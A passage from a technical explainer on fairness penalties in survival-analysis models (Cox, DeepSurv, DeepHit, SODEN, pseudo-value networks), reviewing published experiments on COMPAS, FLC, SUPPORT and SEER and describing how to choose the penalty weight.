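In the gradient, the maximum selects the group and the absolute value gives the sign. The factor exp(βᵀx) appears because the derivative of the exponential function is the same function, so people with high partial hazards have the most influence on how the penalty changes the model.

This is easiest to see in the example if we treat each person's log-risk score as a free variable. Each entry below is the rate at which a quantity changes as that person's score rises.

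| Person | Loss | Group penalty | Loss + group penalty (λ = 1) | Log-ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0.00 | +0.67 |
| B1 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| A2 | +0.58 | +0.25 | +0.83 | +0.33 |
| B2 | +0.32 | −0.05 | +0.27 | −0.20 |

The slope of the loss for each person is the sum of their shares at every event for which they were at risk, minus 1 if they had the event themselves. A1 was at risk only at time 1, with a share of 0.50, so the slope is 0.50 − 1 = −0.50. Raising A1's score would improve the fit, because A1 had the event first, but it would also raise group A's average. With λ = 1, the two effects cancel exactly.

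The next step moves every score by 0.1 times its slope, in the opposite direction. With the group penalty included, this lowers the penalty from 0.500 to 0.469 and the loss from 1.792 to 1.714. Without it, the loss falls slightly further, to 1.709, but the groups' deviation grows to 0.505. In a real model the scores cannot move separately because they all depend on β, so training multiplies each person's slope by their features and adds up the results to get the slope for each coefficient.

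The group penalty's slopes add up to 0.75 in group A and −0.25 in group B, so most of its correction comes from lowering scores in group A, the high-hazard group. The log-ratio penalty's slopes add up to 1 and −1, which spreads the correction evenly between the groups.

The absolute value of the gap, |g|, has no single slope at g = 0, where software normally uses a slope of zero. On either side, the slope stays the same size however small the gap becomes, so training with a fixed step size can overshoot, reverse the sign of the gap, and overshoot again. Taking smaller steps towards the end of training reduces this. Another remedy is to replace |g| with √(g² + ε) for some small ε, so that the slope falls smoothly to zero as the gap closes.

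The maximum has corners where groups tie for the largest deviation. In the four-person example both groups deviate by 0.5, and two equally large groups will always tie. Such a tie is harmless because either group's deviation gives the same slopes. With three groups, a tie can matter. Suppose the groups are equally large and have averages of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so that the top and bottom groups tie. Splitting the slope between them lowers the top group, raises the bottom one and leaves the middle one unchanged. Using only the top group's deviation would also raise the middle group, although it is already at the population average.

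Which of these happens depends on the function the developer calls. In PyTorch, the library that Keya and colleagues used, *torch.amax* divides the gradient evenly among tied values, according to its documentation. The library's ordinary maximum, applied along one chosen dimension, passes the gradient to only one of them. Exact ties are rare in real data with three or more groups, but training tends to produce near-ties. As the most distant group moves closer to the average, another group becomes the most distant, and the correction switches to it.

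### How Keya and colleagues tested the penalties

COMPAS is the reoffending dataset, FLC is the blood-protein study, and SUPPORT is the study of seriously ill hospital patients. The people in FLC were residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, aged 50 or older.

| | COMPAS | FLC | SUPPORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Reoffending | Death | Death |
| People | 10,314 | 7,874 | 9,105 |
| Features | 6 | 6 | 14 |
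| Had the event | 26.8% | 27.6% | 68.1% |
| Median time to event | 173 days | 2,165 days | 58 days |
| Attribute in the group penalty | Race | Age | Age |
| Attributes in the log-ratio penalty | Race, sex | Age, sex | Age, sex, race |
| Training / development / test (approx.) | 6,600 / 1,650 / 2,060 | 5,040 / 1,260 / 1,570 | 5,830 / 1,460 / 1,820 |

Every attribute has two values. Race is White or African-American in COMPAS and White or non-White in SUPPORT, sex is male or female, and age is up to 65 or over 65. The log-ratio penalty therefore compares four subgroups in COMPAS and FLC, and eight in SUPPORT.

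Keya and colleagues do not give the group sizes for these codings. For SUPPORT, *Fair and Interpretable Models for Survival Analysis* (Rahman and Purushotham, 2022) lists 7,190 White, 1,391 Black, 290 Hispanic and 79 Asian patients in a slightly smaller copy of the data. Merging the last three groups gives a non-White group of 1,760, about 20 percent of the total. Dividing that group by age and sex leaves an average of about 280 people per subgroup for training and fewer than 90 for testing. If the developers had kept the four categories separate, the test set would have held about 16 Asian patients, and chance variation in their average partial hazard could easily have determined the value of the penalty.

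Keya and colleagues used the whole training set in each of the 500 training steps for the group and log-ratio penalties, because small batches contain too few members of some groups to give reliable averages. The individual penalty doesn't use groups, but it compares every pair of people, which is slow on thousands of records, so they trained those models on batches of 128.

### Results for the linear models

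All figures in the table are for the test set. "Deviation" is the value of the group penalty for the attribute listed above, and "log ratio" is the value of the penalty for intersecting groups.

| Data | Penalty in training | Concordance index | Log partial likelihood | Deviation | Log ratio | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 0.665 | −7.095 | 0.420 | 1.082 | 0.188 |
| | Group | 0.658 | −7.117 | 0.077 | 0.242 | 0.181 |
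| | Log-ratio | 0.645 | −7.154 | 0.042 | 0.107 | 0.179 |
| | Individual | 0.590 | −7.250 | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| FLC | None | 0.803 | −6.374 | 3.003 | 2.833 | 0.224 |
| | Group | 0.777 | −6.796 | 0.288 | 0.747 | 0.195 |
| | Log-ratio | 0.789 | −6.730 | 0.396 | 0.661 | 0.198 |
| | Individual | 0.805 | −6.708 | 0.444 | 0.823 | 0.199 |
| SUPPORT | None | 0.738 | −6.647 | 0.284 | 0.826 | 0.247 |
| | Group | 0.708 | −6.732 | 0.063 | 0.377 | 0.231 |
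| | Log-ratio | 0.718 | −6.731 | 0.008 | 0.214 | 0.231 |
| | Individual | 0.713 | −6.897 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.221 |

The group penalty looks less effective when measured by log ratios than by deviations. In the FLC data, the subgroup with the highest average partial hazard had 17 times the average of the lowest before the penalty and 2.1 times afterwards. One subgroup therefore still had about double the average hazard of another, even though the deviation between age groups had fallen by 90 percent. In SUPPORT the ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.5, and in COMPAS from 3.0 to 1.3.

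The loss of fit is also larger than the concordance index suggests. At each event, the partial likelihood is the share of the total partial hazard that belongs to the person who had the event. The log partial likelihood is averaged over events, so its change gives the typical relative fall in that share, which was about 2 percent in COMPAS, 8 percent in SUPPORT and 34 percent in FLC. The FLC model still ranks people in nearly the same order, but their predicted risks are much closer together.

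A simple way to get this combination is to halve all the coefficients of a linear Cox model, which replaces each partial hazard with its square root. In the four-person example, the partial hazards become 1.41, 0.89, 1.00 and 0.45. The order of the four people stays the same, so the concordance index does too. The group penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.27, and the loss rises from 1.79 to 2.31. Shrinking the coefficients further would bring every partial hazard, and therefore both group averages, close to 1.

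The results for the individual penalty suggest that shrinkage accounts for a good part of the reduction. That penalty does not use the groups, yet in FLC it removed 85 percent of the deviation between age groups while the concordance index rose slightly, from 0.803 to 0.805. In SUPPORT it left a smaller deviation than the group penalty did, with a slightly higher concordance index. Keya and colleagues instead suggest that treating individuals or subgroups alike is a harder constraint, and that meeting it automatically makes the broader groups alike too. The two explanations are compatible, since making everyone's partial hazard similar is one way of meeting the harder constraint. But a developer who wants to change how groups compare, and not just bring all partial hazards closer together, should look at more than the deviation.

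Differences between the penalised models are harder to interpret. In SUPPORT, the log-ratio penalty gave both a smaller deviation and better ranking than the group penalty. But each row of the table comes from a single split of the data, so a different test set might reverse some of these comparisons. In Keya and colleagues' neural-network models, the measured deviations were even closer to zero.

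### What happened when others reran the models

*Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* reports results for linear Cox models with the same group penalty, averaged over ten training runs. On FLC, the ordinary Cox model had a deviation of 3.03 and a concordance index of 0.803, almost matching the results of Keya and colleagues. With the penalty, the deviation fell only to 1.18, with a standard deviation of 0.69 over the ten runs. The likely reason is that Hu and Chen chose λ differently, since they selected the model with the lowest concordance imparity rather than the smallest deviation.

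On SUPPORT they used sex as the attribute. The penalty reduced an already small deviation from 0.044 to 0.003 with no loss of concordance. That fits the theory, because closing a small gap requires only a small change to the model. But the concordance index was only about 0.60, compared with 0.74 in Keya and colleagues' experiments, so the two teams probably prepared the data differently.

In the third dataset, which covers 4,024 breast cancer patients, the penalised model had a larger deviation between White and non-White patients than the ordinary model, 0.31 against 0.12. Including the penalty in the loss therefore did not guarantee a smaller gap among new patients. If training reaches the exact minimum, a positive λ cannot increase the penalty on the training data, so the increase must come from incomplete training, differences between the training and test patients, or other settings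 that changed along with λ.

Rahman and Purushotham found that penalised Cox models behaved much like ordinary ones. In their FLC data, the largest deviation between age groups in average survival probability was 0.209 without the penalty and 0.208 with it. However, they set λ to 0.1 for every model, whereas Keya and colleagues used 0.7 for their group-penalised FLC model. The penalty may have had little effect because λ was too low.

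### Better Brier scores

Every penalised linear model in Keya and colleagues' experiments had a lower Brier score on the test set than the ordinary Cox model. They had expected the penalty to reduce accuracy, and they attribute the improvement to less overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data. A penalty that constrains the coefficients can have this effect, as ordinary penalties on large coefficients do.

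The comparison of training and test results gives this some support:

| Data | Penalty in training | Concordance, training | Concordance, test | Brier, training | Brier, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 0.686 | 0.665 | 0.153 | 0.188 |
| | Group | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.161 | 0.181 |
| FLC | None | 0.794 | 0.803 | 0.130 | 0.224 |
| | Group | 0.758 | 0.777 | 0.161 | 0.195 |

The ordinary model has the better Brier score on the training data but the worse one on the test data, and in COMPAS its ranking also gets worse on new people. This pattern suggests mild overfitting.

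The FLC results don't fit the explanation nearly as well. The ordinary model ranks people better on the test set than on the training set, but its Brier score is more than 70 percent worse. A linear model with six features also seems unlikely to overfit so badly to about 5,000 people, of whom nearly 1,400 died. If we ignore censoring, giving everyone the same 28 percent chance of dying would produce a Brier score of about 0.20 at the end of follow-up. A model that ranks people this well should easily beat that, but the ordinary model does worse, at 0.224.

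Good ranking with poor probabilities suggests an error in the overall level of predicted risk. That level depends on the baseline hazard, which is not used in training. If the baseline was wrong for the test set, or the evaluation handled censoring differently there, a model with compressed partial hazards might have been less affected by the error. This is a guess, but it would explain why the Brier score and the concordance index moved in opposite directions.

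Results from other experiments are mixed. In *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, the group penalty lowered the Brier score on FLC, averaged over follow-up time, from 0.174 to 0.149. All ten runs used the same test set, so the improvement was not an accident of training, but it could be peculiar to those test patients. The score barely changed on the other two datasets. In *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, Zhang and Weiss (2022) used four datasets to test a group-penalised model based on Keya and colleagues' work. Its Brier score was worse than that of an unpenalised neural-network Cox model on all four, and worse than that of an ordinary Cox model on three. Developers therefore cannot count on the penalty to improve predicted probabilities.

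## Moving the penalty to other survival models

The Cox penalty can be adapted to any model that learns by gradient descent. The developer adds λ times a gap between group averages to the model's loss, but the quantity to average depends on the model. A Cox model gives each person a single number, the partial hazard, which holds for the whole follow-up. Most newer survival models predict a curve, so the developer has to decide which points on it to average. λ also needs a new value, because the size of the gap depends on the quantity averaged. In the FLC data, the ordinary Cox model's largest deviation between age groups is about 3 in partial hazards but only about 0.2 in survival probabilities.

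### What the other models predict

DeepSurv is a Cox model in which a neural network computes the log-risk score. It keeps the partial likelihood as its loss, so developers can use the penalty on partial hazards without modification. But unlike a linear Cox model without an intercept, the network can lower everyone's log-risk score by the same constant. This multiplies all partial hazards by the same factor, which shrinks the gap between groups and leaves the partial likelihood unchanged.

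A runaway shift of this kind may explain an odd result from Hu and Chen. On FLC, with age as the attribute, their penalised DeepSurv models ranked people almost as well as the ordinary models did, with a concordance index of 0.799 against 0.807. However, their average Brier score worsened from 0.177 to 0.419. A model that gave everyone a 50 percent chance of survival at every date would score about 0.25. The standard deviation of the penalised models' Brier score over ten runs was 0.25, so training probably failed badly in some runs and worked in others.

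Pseudo-value models turn survival analysis into ordinary regression. They start from the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which takes the share of people still under observation who do not have the event at each event time and multiplies these shares together. For the four registrants in the nursing-home example, the estimate at month 12 is 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.375. A person's pseudo-value is n times the estimate for all n people, minus n − 1 times the estimate without that person. This gives 0 for Ann, −0.5 for Ben, 0.5 for Carl and 1.5 for Dora. The four values average 0.375, and Carl has a pseudo-value even though nobody knows his status at month 12. A network can then learn to predict these values from the features.

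Rahman and Purushotham's loss is the average of J(1 − 2S) + S², where J is a person's pseudo-value and S is their predicted survival probability. They introduced it because squared error might converge poorly on heavily censored data. But that expression equals (J − S)² + J − J², and the last two terms do not depend on the model, so gradient descent takes the same steps with either loss.

DeepHit divides the follow-up into a fixed set of dates, and its network outputs the probability that the event happens at each one. The survival probability at a date is the sum of the probabilities for later dates. The loss has two parts. One is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the network assigns a high probability to the date of an observed event or, for a censored person, to survival past the last observation. The other compares pairs of people in which one had the event before the other's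 recorded time. It grows if the person who had the earlier event had the higher predicted survival at the date of that event.

SODEN works in continuous time. Its network takes the time, the cumulative hazard so far and the person's features, and outputs the hazard at that time. A numerical solver integrates the hazard from time zero to give the cumulative hazard H(t), and the survival probability is exp(−H(t)). Each person's loss is H at their recorded time, minus the logarithm of the hazard at that time if they had the event.

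DeepHit and SODEN do not assume proportional hazards, so two people's survival curves can cross. One person may have the higher risk over one year but the lower risk over five. The ranking of people by risk therefore depends on the time point chosen, so Hu and Chen calculate concordance imparity at three time points for these models and average the results.

### Averaging survival probabilities

All of these models can produce S(t|x), and Rahman and Purushotham define a group penalty on it:

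F(t) = maxₐ | average of S(t|x) in group a − average of S(t|x) over everyone |

In a Cox model or DeepSurv, this penalty also requires an estimate of the baseline hazard during training.

Equalising groups' average partial hazards does not necessarily equalise their average survival. Suppose both members of one group have a partial hazard of 1, and the two members of another have 0.2 and 1.8. Both groups average 1, so the Cox penalty is zero. When baseline survival is 0.5, the first group's average survival is 0.500. The second group's survival probabilities are 0.5^0.2, or 0.871, and 0.5^1.8, or 0.287, which average 0.579. The averages differ because survival is a nonlinear function of the partial hazard. Lowering the partial hazard from 1 to 0.2 adds 37 percentage points to survival, while raising it from 1 to 1.8 subtracts only 21.

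The difference also depends on the date. The table gives each group's average survival as baseline survival falls, and adds a third group with partial hazards of 0.2 and 2.95.

| Baseline survival | Partial hazards 1 and 1 | 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.2 and 2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.856 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.579 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.390 | 0.367 |

While events are rare, a person's risk is roughly proportional to their partial hazard, so the two targets nearly coincide. They diverge as more events occur. The third group shows the reverse problem. Its average survival at the middle date matches the first group's, so a penalty on survival at that date would be zero for this pair, although the third group's average partial hazard is 58 percent higher. Its average survival is 4 percentage points lower than the first group's at the early date and 17 points higher at the late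 one.

The two penalties also affect different people most strongly. In a Cox model, a small increase in a person's log-risk score changes their survival probability, S, at the rate S·log S. This rate is largest in magnitude when S is 37 percent and close to zero for people who are almost certain to survive or almost certain not to. The partial hazard instead changes fastest for people at highest risk.

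This matters a lot for a waiting list, because the people at highest risk are the ones competing for places. Someone with a partial hazard of 10 has a survival probability of 35 percent at a date when baseline survival is 0.9, and the penalty acts on them strongly. When baseline survival has fallen to 0.5, their survival probability is 0.1 percent and the penalty hardly affects them. If a developer wants a survival penalty to change who is at the top of the list, an early date is the better choice.

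### Choosing the dates

If the model supports a decision about a fixed period, such as admission within two years, the end of that period is the obvious date to use. Researchers without a particular decision in mind have tended to use percentiles of the recorded times. Rahman and Purushotham show feature effects at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and Hu and Chen evaluate their models at the same three.

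These percentiles can be a poor choice because recorded times include censoring times. In Rahman and Purushotham's copy of FLC, the three dates are days 2,913, 4,308 and 4,775. Half of the recorded deaths had happened by day 2,084, before the first date, and three-quarters by day 3,245, before the second. The dates fall late because 70 percent of the people are censored, most of them after more than 4,000 days. A longer study would move the dates even if nobody's risk changed. Percentiles of the event times alone would follow the deaths more closely.

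With several dates, the usual approach is to average the penalty over them. The absolute value should be taken at each date before averaging, because differences with opposite signs otherwise partly cancel. Between the first and third groups in the table above, the differences in survival are −0.044, 0 and 0.167. Their plain average is 0.041, while the average of their absolute values is 0.070. Averaging over the whole follow-up includes every date and gives each month the same weight, so the late months can dominate the penalty if follow-up continues long after most events.

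The number of dates can also change the penalty's effective weight. As written, Rahman and Purushotham's training objectives for individual and censoring-based penalties sum the loss over all dates but average the penalty over them. With ten dates, their λ of 0.1 has the same effect as a λ of 0.01 in an objective that averages both.

### Correcting a finished model

Someone who buys or inherits a model may be unable to retrain it. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* describes a way to apply a survival penalty anyway, by mixing the finished model's predictions with those of a simpler model:

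S(t|x) = α(x) · S_finished(t|x) + (1 − α(x)) · S_simple(t|x)

The weight α(x) is a logistic function of the person's features, so it lies between 0 and 1. The simple model is a Cox model with a constant baseline hazard of 1, so S_simple(t|x) = exp(−t · exp(γᵀx)), where γ is the vector of coefficients. Training leaves the finished model unchanged and fits γ and the coefficients of α by minimising the average distance between the mixed and original predictions plus λ times the time-averaged group penalty.

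A weighted average of two survival curves is always a valid survival curve, which starts at 1 and never rises. An earlier method, FRAPPÉ, instead adds a correction to the original prediction. Adding a correction to a survival curve could produce probabilities above 1 or a chance of survival that increases with time.

If α is the same for everyone, the gap between groups in the mixed predictions is α times the finished model's gap plus (1 − α) times the simple model's gap. Suppose the finished model has a gap of 10 percentage points and α is 0.6. Mixing in a simple model with no gap leaves a gap of 6 points. To close it completely, the simple model would need a gap of 15 points in the opposite direction. It would have to predict much lower survival for one group purely to offset the finished model. A lower α avoids this but moves everyone's prediction further from the original.

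The method does not need gradients from the finished model, so it also works for models that gradient descent cannot train, such as random forests. It requires the sensitive attribute for fitting but not for predicting for a new person. Neither part of the objective uses observed event times, so the mixture stays close to the original predictions whether or not they were right. In experiments on eight datasets covering classification, regression and survival analysis, the method reduced group differences in a range of settings, and λ controlled the trade-off with predictive performance.

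The simple model's predicted survival depends on the unit of time, so the unit is worth checking before reusing the model. With a baseline hazard of 1 per day, a person with a partial hazard of 1 has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five days. Rescaling time or adding a constant to the features fixes this.

### Experiments with pseudo-value models

Rahman and Purushotham's main results come from networks trained with an individual penalty on survival probabilities. They show the effect of the group penalty in only one experiment, on SUPPORT. That experiment used an additive model, in which a separate small network handles each feature, so each feature's contribution to the prediction can be plotted. Adding the penalty nearly eliminated the difference in sex's contribution between men and women, and in race's contribution between White and non-White patients.

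This means the model had nearly stopped using sex and race directly. The groups' average predictions may still have differed, because the model had 32 features and the others could differ between groups. A plot of the groups' average survival curves would have tested this more directly.

The table compares the additive model with and without the individual penalty, using the largest deviation of any group's average survival from the population average. The data include breast cancer patients from SEER, a US cancer registry.

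| Data and attribute | No penalty | Individual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FLC, age | 0.158 | 0.139 |
| FLC, sex | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| SUPPORT, age | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| SUPPORT, race | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| SEER, age | 0.185 | 0.173 |
| SEER, race | 0.095 | 0.107 |

With this penalty, which ignores groups, the deviation fell in four cases and rose in two. The reductions may not be entirely due to the penalty, because Rahman and Purushotham trained the unpenalised networks for up to 5,000 passes through the data but the penalised ones for at most 100. A network trained for less time often gives people more similar predictions, and that alone can narrow the gap between groups.

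They also tried weighting each person by the inverse of their estimated probability of remaining uncensored, for cases where censoring depends on a person's features. With an ordinary network on FLC, this lowered the deviation between age groups from 0.122 to 0.090 but raised the Brier score from 0.137 to 0.462. The same happened on SEER, where the Brier score rose from 0.165 to 0.474. Both scores are far worse than if the model had given everyone a 50 percent chance, so reducing the deviation was of little value.

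### A censoring term that does not compare groups

Censoring can make a model predict a survival gap between groups that does not exist. Rahman and Purushotham demonstrated this on SEER patients whose deaths were all recorded. An ordinary network predicted similar survival for each racial group. After the researchers relabelled some White patients as censored and shortened those patients' recorded times, the network predicted higher survival for White patients than for the others. A network with the individual penalty gave the groups more similar survival curves, which was the right correction here because the researchers had created the gap.

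To deal with such bias, they propose a "censoring-based group fairness" term:

C(t) = 1/(N_c · N_u) · Σ max(0, |S(t|xᵢ) − S(t|xⱼ)| − α · d(xᵢ, xⱼ))

N_c and N_u are the numbers of censored and uncensored people, d measures how different two people's features are, and α is now a fixed scaling factor. The sum runs over pairs of a censored person i and an uncensored person j from the same group where i's recorded time is no later than j's.

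Both people in every pair belong to the same group, so the term never compares one group with another. If a model gives everyone in one group a 90 percent chance of survival and everyone in another a 30 percent chance, C(t) is zero. The term may help stop a model from treating people differently because they were censored, but despite its name, it does not enforce statistical parity.

The censoring-based term can even be smaller for the attribute with the larger gap in average survival. Hu and Chen evaluated an unpenalised DeepHit model on FLC by age and by sex. The deviation in average survival was 0.072 between age groups and 0.015 between the sexes, but the censoring-based term was 0.0022 for age and 0.0055 for sex. This is probably because most deaths were among older people and most censored people were younger, so few pairs shared an age group, but the formula still divided by the number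 of all possible pairs.

Hu and Chen also trained linear Cox models with this term and, separately, with the group penalty on partial hazards. The table shows the largest deviation in average predictions. This was very probably measured on survival probabilities, because the values are far too small for partial hazards. Their SEER data covered 28,018 breast cancer patients.

| Data and attribute | Deviation, no penalty | Deviation, partial-hazard penalty | Deviation, censoring term | Concordance, no penalty | Concordance, partial-hazard penalty |
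|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC, age | 0.191 | 0.072 | 0.173 | 0.803 | 0.786 |
| SUPPORT, age | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.052 | 0.603 | 0.586 |
| SUPPORT, sex | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| SUPPORT, race | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.603 | 0.601 |
| SEER, age | 0.168 | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.703 | 0.652 |
| SEER, race | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.703 | 0.695 |

The penalty on partial hazards reduced the gap in survival by 63 to 98 percent. Equal partial hazards and equal survival are different targets, but in these linear models, moving towards one also meant moving towards the other. The largest drop in the concordance index was 7 percent, for age in SEER.

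The censoring-based term barely changed the gaps, partly because it was so small. In the ordinary Cox model on FLC, its value for age was only 0.0044, so even with λ = 1, the largest value Hu and Chen tried, it added almost nothing to the loss. They chose λ from the same three values for both penalties. A much larger λ might have had more effect, but the formula gives little reason to expect parity.

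### DeepHit and SODEN with the censoring term

Hu and Chen again used the censoring-based term as the group penalty for DeepHit and SODEN. They compared these models with their own method, which trains for the worst-off subpopulations. Among models whose concordance index fell by no more than 5 percent on validation data, they chose the one with the lowest value of the term. Each cell below gives the test result without the penalty and then with it, averaged over ten runs.

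| Model | Data and attribute | Concordance | Concordance imparity (%) | Deviation in average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHit | FLC, age | 0.794 → 0.745 | 1.20 → 2.11 | 0.072 → 0.033 |
| | SUPPORT, age | 0.603 → 0.577 | 3.59 → 1.02 | 0.020 → 0.007 |
| | SUPPORT, sex | 0.603 → 0.577 | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.010 → 0.004 |
| | SUPPORT, race | 0.603 → 0.581 | 1.23 → 0.74 | 0.011 → 0.006 |
| | SEER, age | 0.716 → 0.699 | 1.45 → 2.10 | 0.060 → 0.019 |
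| | SEER, race | 0.716 → 0.699 | 3.28 → 1.68 | 0.018 → 0.009 |
| SODEN | FLC, age | 0.779 → 0.781 | 1.18 → 1.73 | 0.010 → 0.005 |
| | FLC, sex | 0.779 → 0.783 | 1.38 → 1.06 | 0.002 → 0.001 |
| | SUPPORT, age | 0.628 → 0.607 | 2.63 → 1.61 | 0.059 → 0.032 |
| | SUPPORT, sex | 0.628 → 0.608 | 1.75 → 1.22 | 0.011 → 0.006 |
| | SUPPORT, race | 0.628 → 0.609 | 1.69 → 1.77 | 0.027 → 0.016 |
| | SEER, age | 0.713 → 0.712 | 0.85 → 0.91 | 0.173 → 0.173 |
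| | SEER, race | 0.713 → 0.712 | 2.49 → 2.47 | 0.061 → 0.066 |

For DeepHit on FLC by sex, the selected models had exactly the same results as the unpenalised ones.

With DeepHit, the deviation in average survival fell by roughly half to two-thirds. The term never compares groups, so it probably narrowed this gap by pulling everyone's predictions closer together. Hu and Chen's measure of differences between individuals supports this, since it fell from 0.033 to 0.017 on FLC by age and from 0.015 to 0.002 on SEER by age. With SODEN, the gaps shrank on SUPPORT, but on SEER they stayed the same or grew slightly.

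The penalty had an unpredictable effect on ranking accuracy within groups. Between age groups, DeepHit's imparity fell sharply on SUPPORT but rose on FLC. The concordance index on FLC fell by 6 percent, slightly more than the limit Hu and Chen had set on the validation data. The improvement on SUPPORT is large compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.4 points). The increase on FLC is less certain, because the unpenalised model's imparity had a standard deviation of 0.8.

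Hu and Chen repeated the selection, this time choosing the model with the lowest imparity on validation data. DeepHit's imparity by age was then 1.19 percent on SUPPORT and 1.23 percent on FLC, where its concordance index was 0.783. The term gave no improvement on FLC even when they selected for equal accuracy.

SODEN's results on FLC deserve some suspicion. Without a penalty, the deviation between age groups was only 0.010, compared with 0.191 for the linear Cox model, though the two models ranked people about equally well. Older people in these data die much more often, so average predictions that close together cannot be right for both groups. SODEN apparently predicted nearly the same survival probability for everyone, with tiny differences that were enough to rank people. A developer who looked only at the deviation would think this model needed no penalty.

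None of these experiments tests the mean-difference penalty F(t) on DeepHit or SODEN, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

### Making the predicted event time independent of group

Do, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization*, avoid the choice of dates by penalising the whole predicted distribution of event times. Imagine drawing a random event time τ for each person from the model's survival curve for that person. Do and colleagues want τ to be independent of the person's group, so they penalise the mutual information between the two, which is zero only under independence:

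minimise −(log-likelihood) + γ · I(group, τ)

Here γ plays the role of λ.

In group a, the chance that τ is later than t is the average of S(t|x) over the group. Independence therefore means that the groups' average survival curves coincide, or equivalently that F(t) = 0 for every t. This condition is stronger than equal averages at three percentiles, and it rules out the crossing curves in the example above.

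Matching the groups' average curves is a weaker condition than statistical parity for individual predictions, because the averages can coincide even if predictions are much more spread out in one group than in the other.

Mutual information rarely has a simple formula here, so a second neural network, ψ, estimates it. ψ gives a score to each combination of a group and an event time, and the estimate is

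average of ψ(aᵢ, τᵢ) − log( average of exp ψ(a′ᵢ, τᵢ) )

where aᵢ is person i's real group and a′ᵢ is a group label from a random reshuffling. If event times carry information about group, ψ can learn to give real combinations higher scores than shuffled ones, and the estimate rises above zero. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of people and simulate an event time for each, usually by picking a random number u between 0 and 1 and finding the time at which S(t|x) = u.
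2. Draw a separate batch of group labels to serve as the shuffled ones.
3. Adjust the survival model to raise the log-likelihood and lower the estimated mutual information.
4. Adjust ψ to raise the estimate, so that it keeps detecting whatever dependence is left.

Do and colleagues' printed update for the third step has its signs reversed. They define ℓ as the log-likelihood and subtract a multiple of ∇ℓ − γ∇I from the parameters, which would worsen the fit and strengthen the dependence. Adding that multiple instead corrects the error. For a Cox model, they estimate the baseline hazard first and then use the full likelihood, because simulating event times requires a complete survival curve.

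When group and event time are nearly independent, their mutual information grows with the square of the gap in survival between groups. For two equally large groups with average survival of 0.500 and 0.579 at some date, the mutual information between group and whether the simulated event has happened by then is about 0.003. Doubling the gap would roughly quadruple it. The penalty therefore acts much like a penalty on the squared gap, pushing much harder on large differences than on small ones. Small differences are also hard to detect, because in a batch of 256 people, a simple estimate of mutual information from counts would average about 0.002 even if group and event time were unrelated.

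Do and colleagues choose γ much as Keya and colleagues chose λ, by minimising the disparity while keeping the loss of performance within a set limit. They report that the method reduced dependence on the sensitive attribute and improved parity on several benchmark datasets, including when censoring had caused the disparity, with a reasonable loss of overall performance.

Their motivating example is a less convincing argument for parity. They trained a neural-network Cox model on FLC and the Framingham heart study without sex as a feature. In both datasets, the model's predictions were about right for men but overstated women's risk, which is a calibration error. If the women outlived the men, as women usually do, the model had already made the sexes look too similar, and a parity penalty would make the error worse. Putting sex back into the model would be a more natural remedy.

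### Does the survival penalty need pseudo-values?

Rahman and Purushotham's penalty, F(t), can be used to train any model whose predicted survival probabilities, S(t|x), change smoothly with its parameters, because F(t) is calculated only from those probabilities and group labels. Such models include Cox models, DeepHit and SODEN. Rahman and Purushotham also present their definitions as constraints for any survival model. Do and colleagues say that the approach "only applies to models with a pseudo value-based loss function", which is true of the two models that Rahman and Purushotham built but not of the penalty.

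Hu and Chen's experiments support this reading. They added the censoring-based term, which also depends on S(t|x), to Cox models, DeepHit and SODEN without using pseudo-values. The ensemble method applies a survival penalty even to a finished model whose loss may be unknown.

The practical obstacles are smaller and differ between models. A Cox model needs an up-to-date baseline hazard each time the penalty is computed during training. DeepHit only gives survival probabilities at the dates on its grid, so the grid should include the dates that matter for the decision. SODEN can give a probability at any date, but its solver must run up to that date for every person in the batch, including people whose records end much earlier.

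## Choosing the penalty weight and estimating group differences

Whatever the model, the developer has to find λ by experiment, because its effect depends on the data. A sound procedure has seven steps:

1. Before training anything, write down the groups, the prediction to average, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and the rule for choosing λ.
2. Split the people into training, validation and test sets, with similar shares of each group and of events in all three. Do and colleagues, for example, used 60, 20 and 20 percent of the data.
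3. Fit the model with λ = 0, using the same code, batch size and number of training steps as for the penalised models.
4. Train over a grid of λ, for example 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and so on, and extend it until the largest value clearly costs too much accuracy.
5. On the validation data, plot each model's accuracy against its group gap.
6. Apply the rule, then evaluate the chosen model and the λ = 0 model on the test data, once.
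7. Repeat everything with new splits and random seeds, and report how much the results vary.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. On FLC, Do and colleagues' group-penalised neural-network Cox model had a Brier score 13.9 percent worse than the ordinary network's. Two other fairness methods for the same model, neither of which equalises group averages, were worse by 13.8 and 13.6 percent, and all three had a concordance index 2.9 percent lower. Much of this loss in performance may come from short training. Over 200 passes through the data, the ordinary network made about 3,700 updates in batches of 256, while the other three used full batches and made only 200. Training a λ = 0 model in the same way as those three would have shown how much of the loss came from short training. Do and colleagues instead suggest that these methods fail because they ignore the baseline hazard.

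Step 7 should include new test sets. Hu and Chen's ten runs all used the same test set, so their standard deviations leave out the variation that comes from which people happened to be in it.

### The 5 percent rule

Keya and colleagues' rule takes the smallest gap on the validation data among models that lose at most 5 percent of the ordinary model's concordance index. Suppose a grid gives these validation results:

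| λ | Concordance index | Brier score | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.740 | 0.170 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.738 | 0.170 | 0.080 |
| 0.3 | 0.732 | 0.172 | 0.050 |
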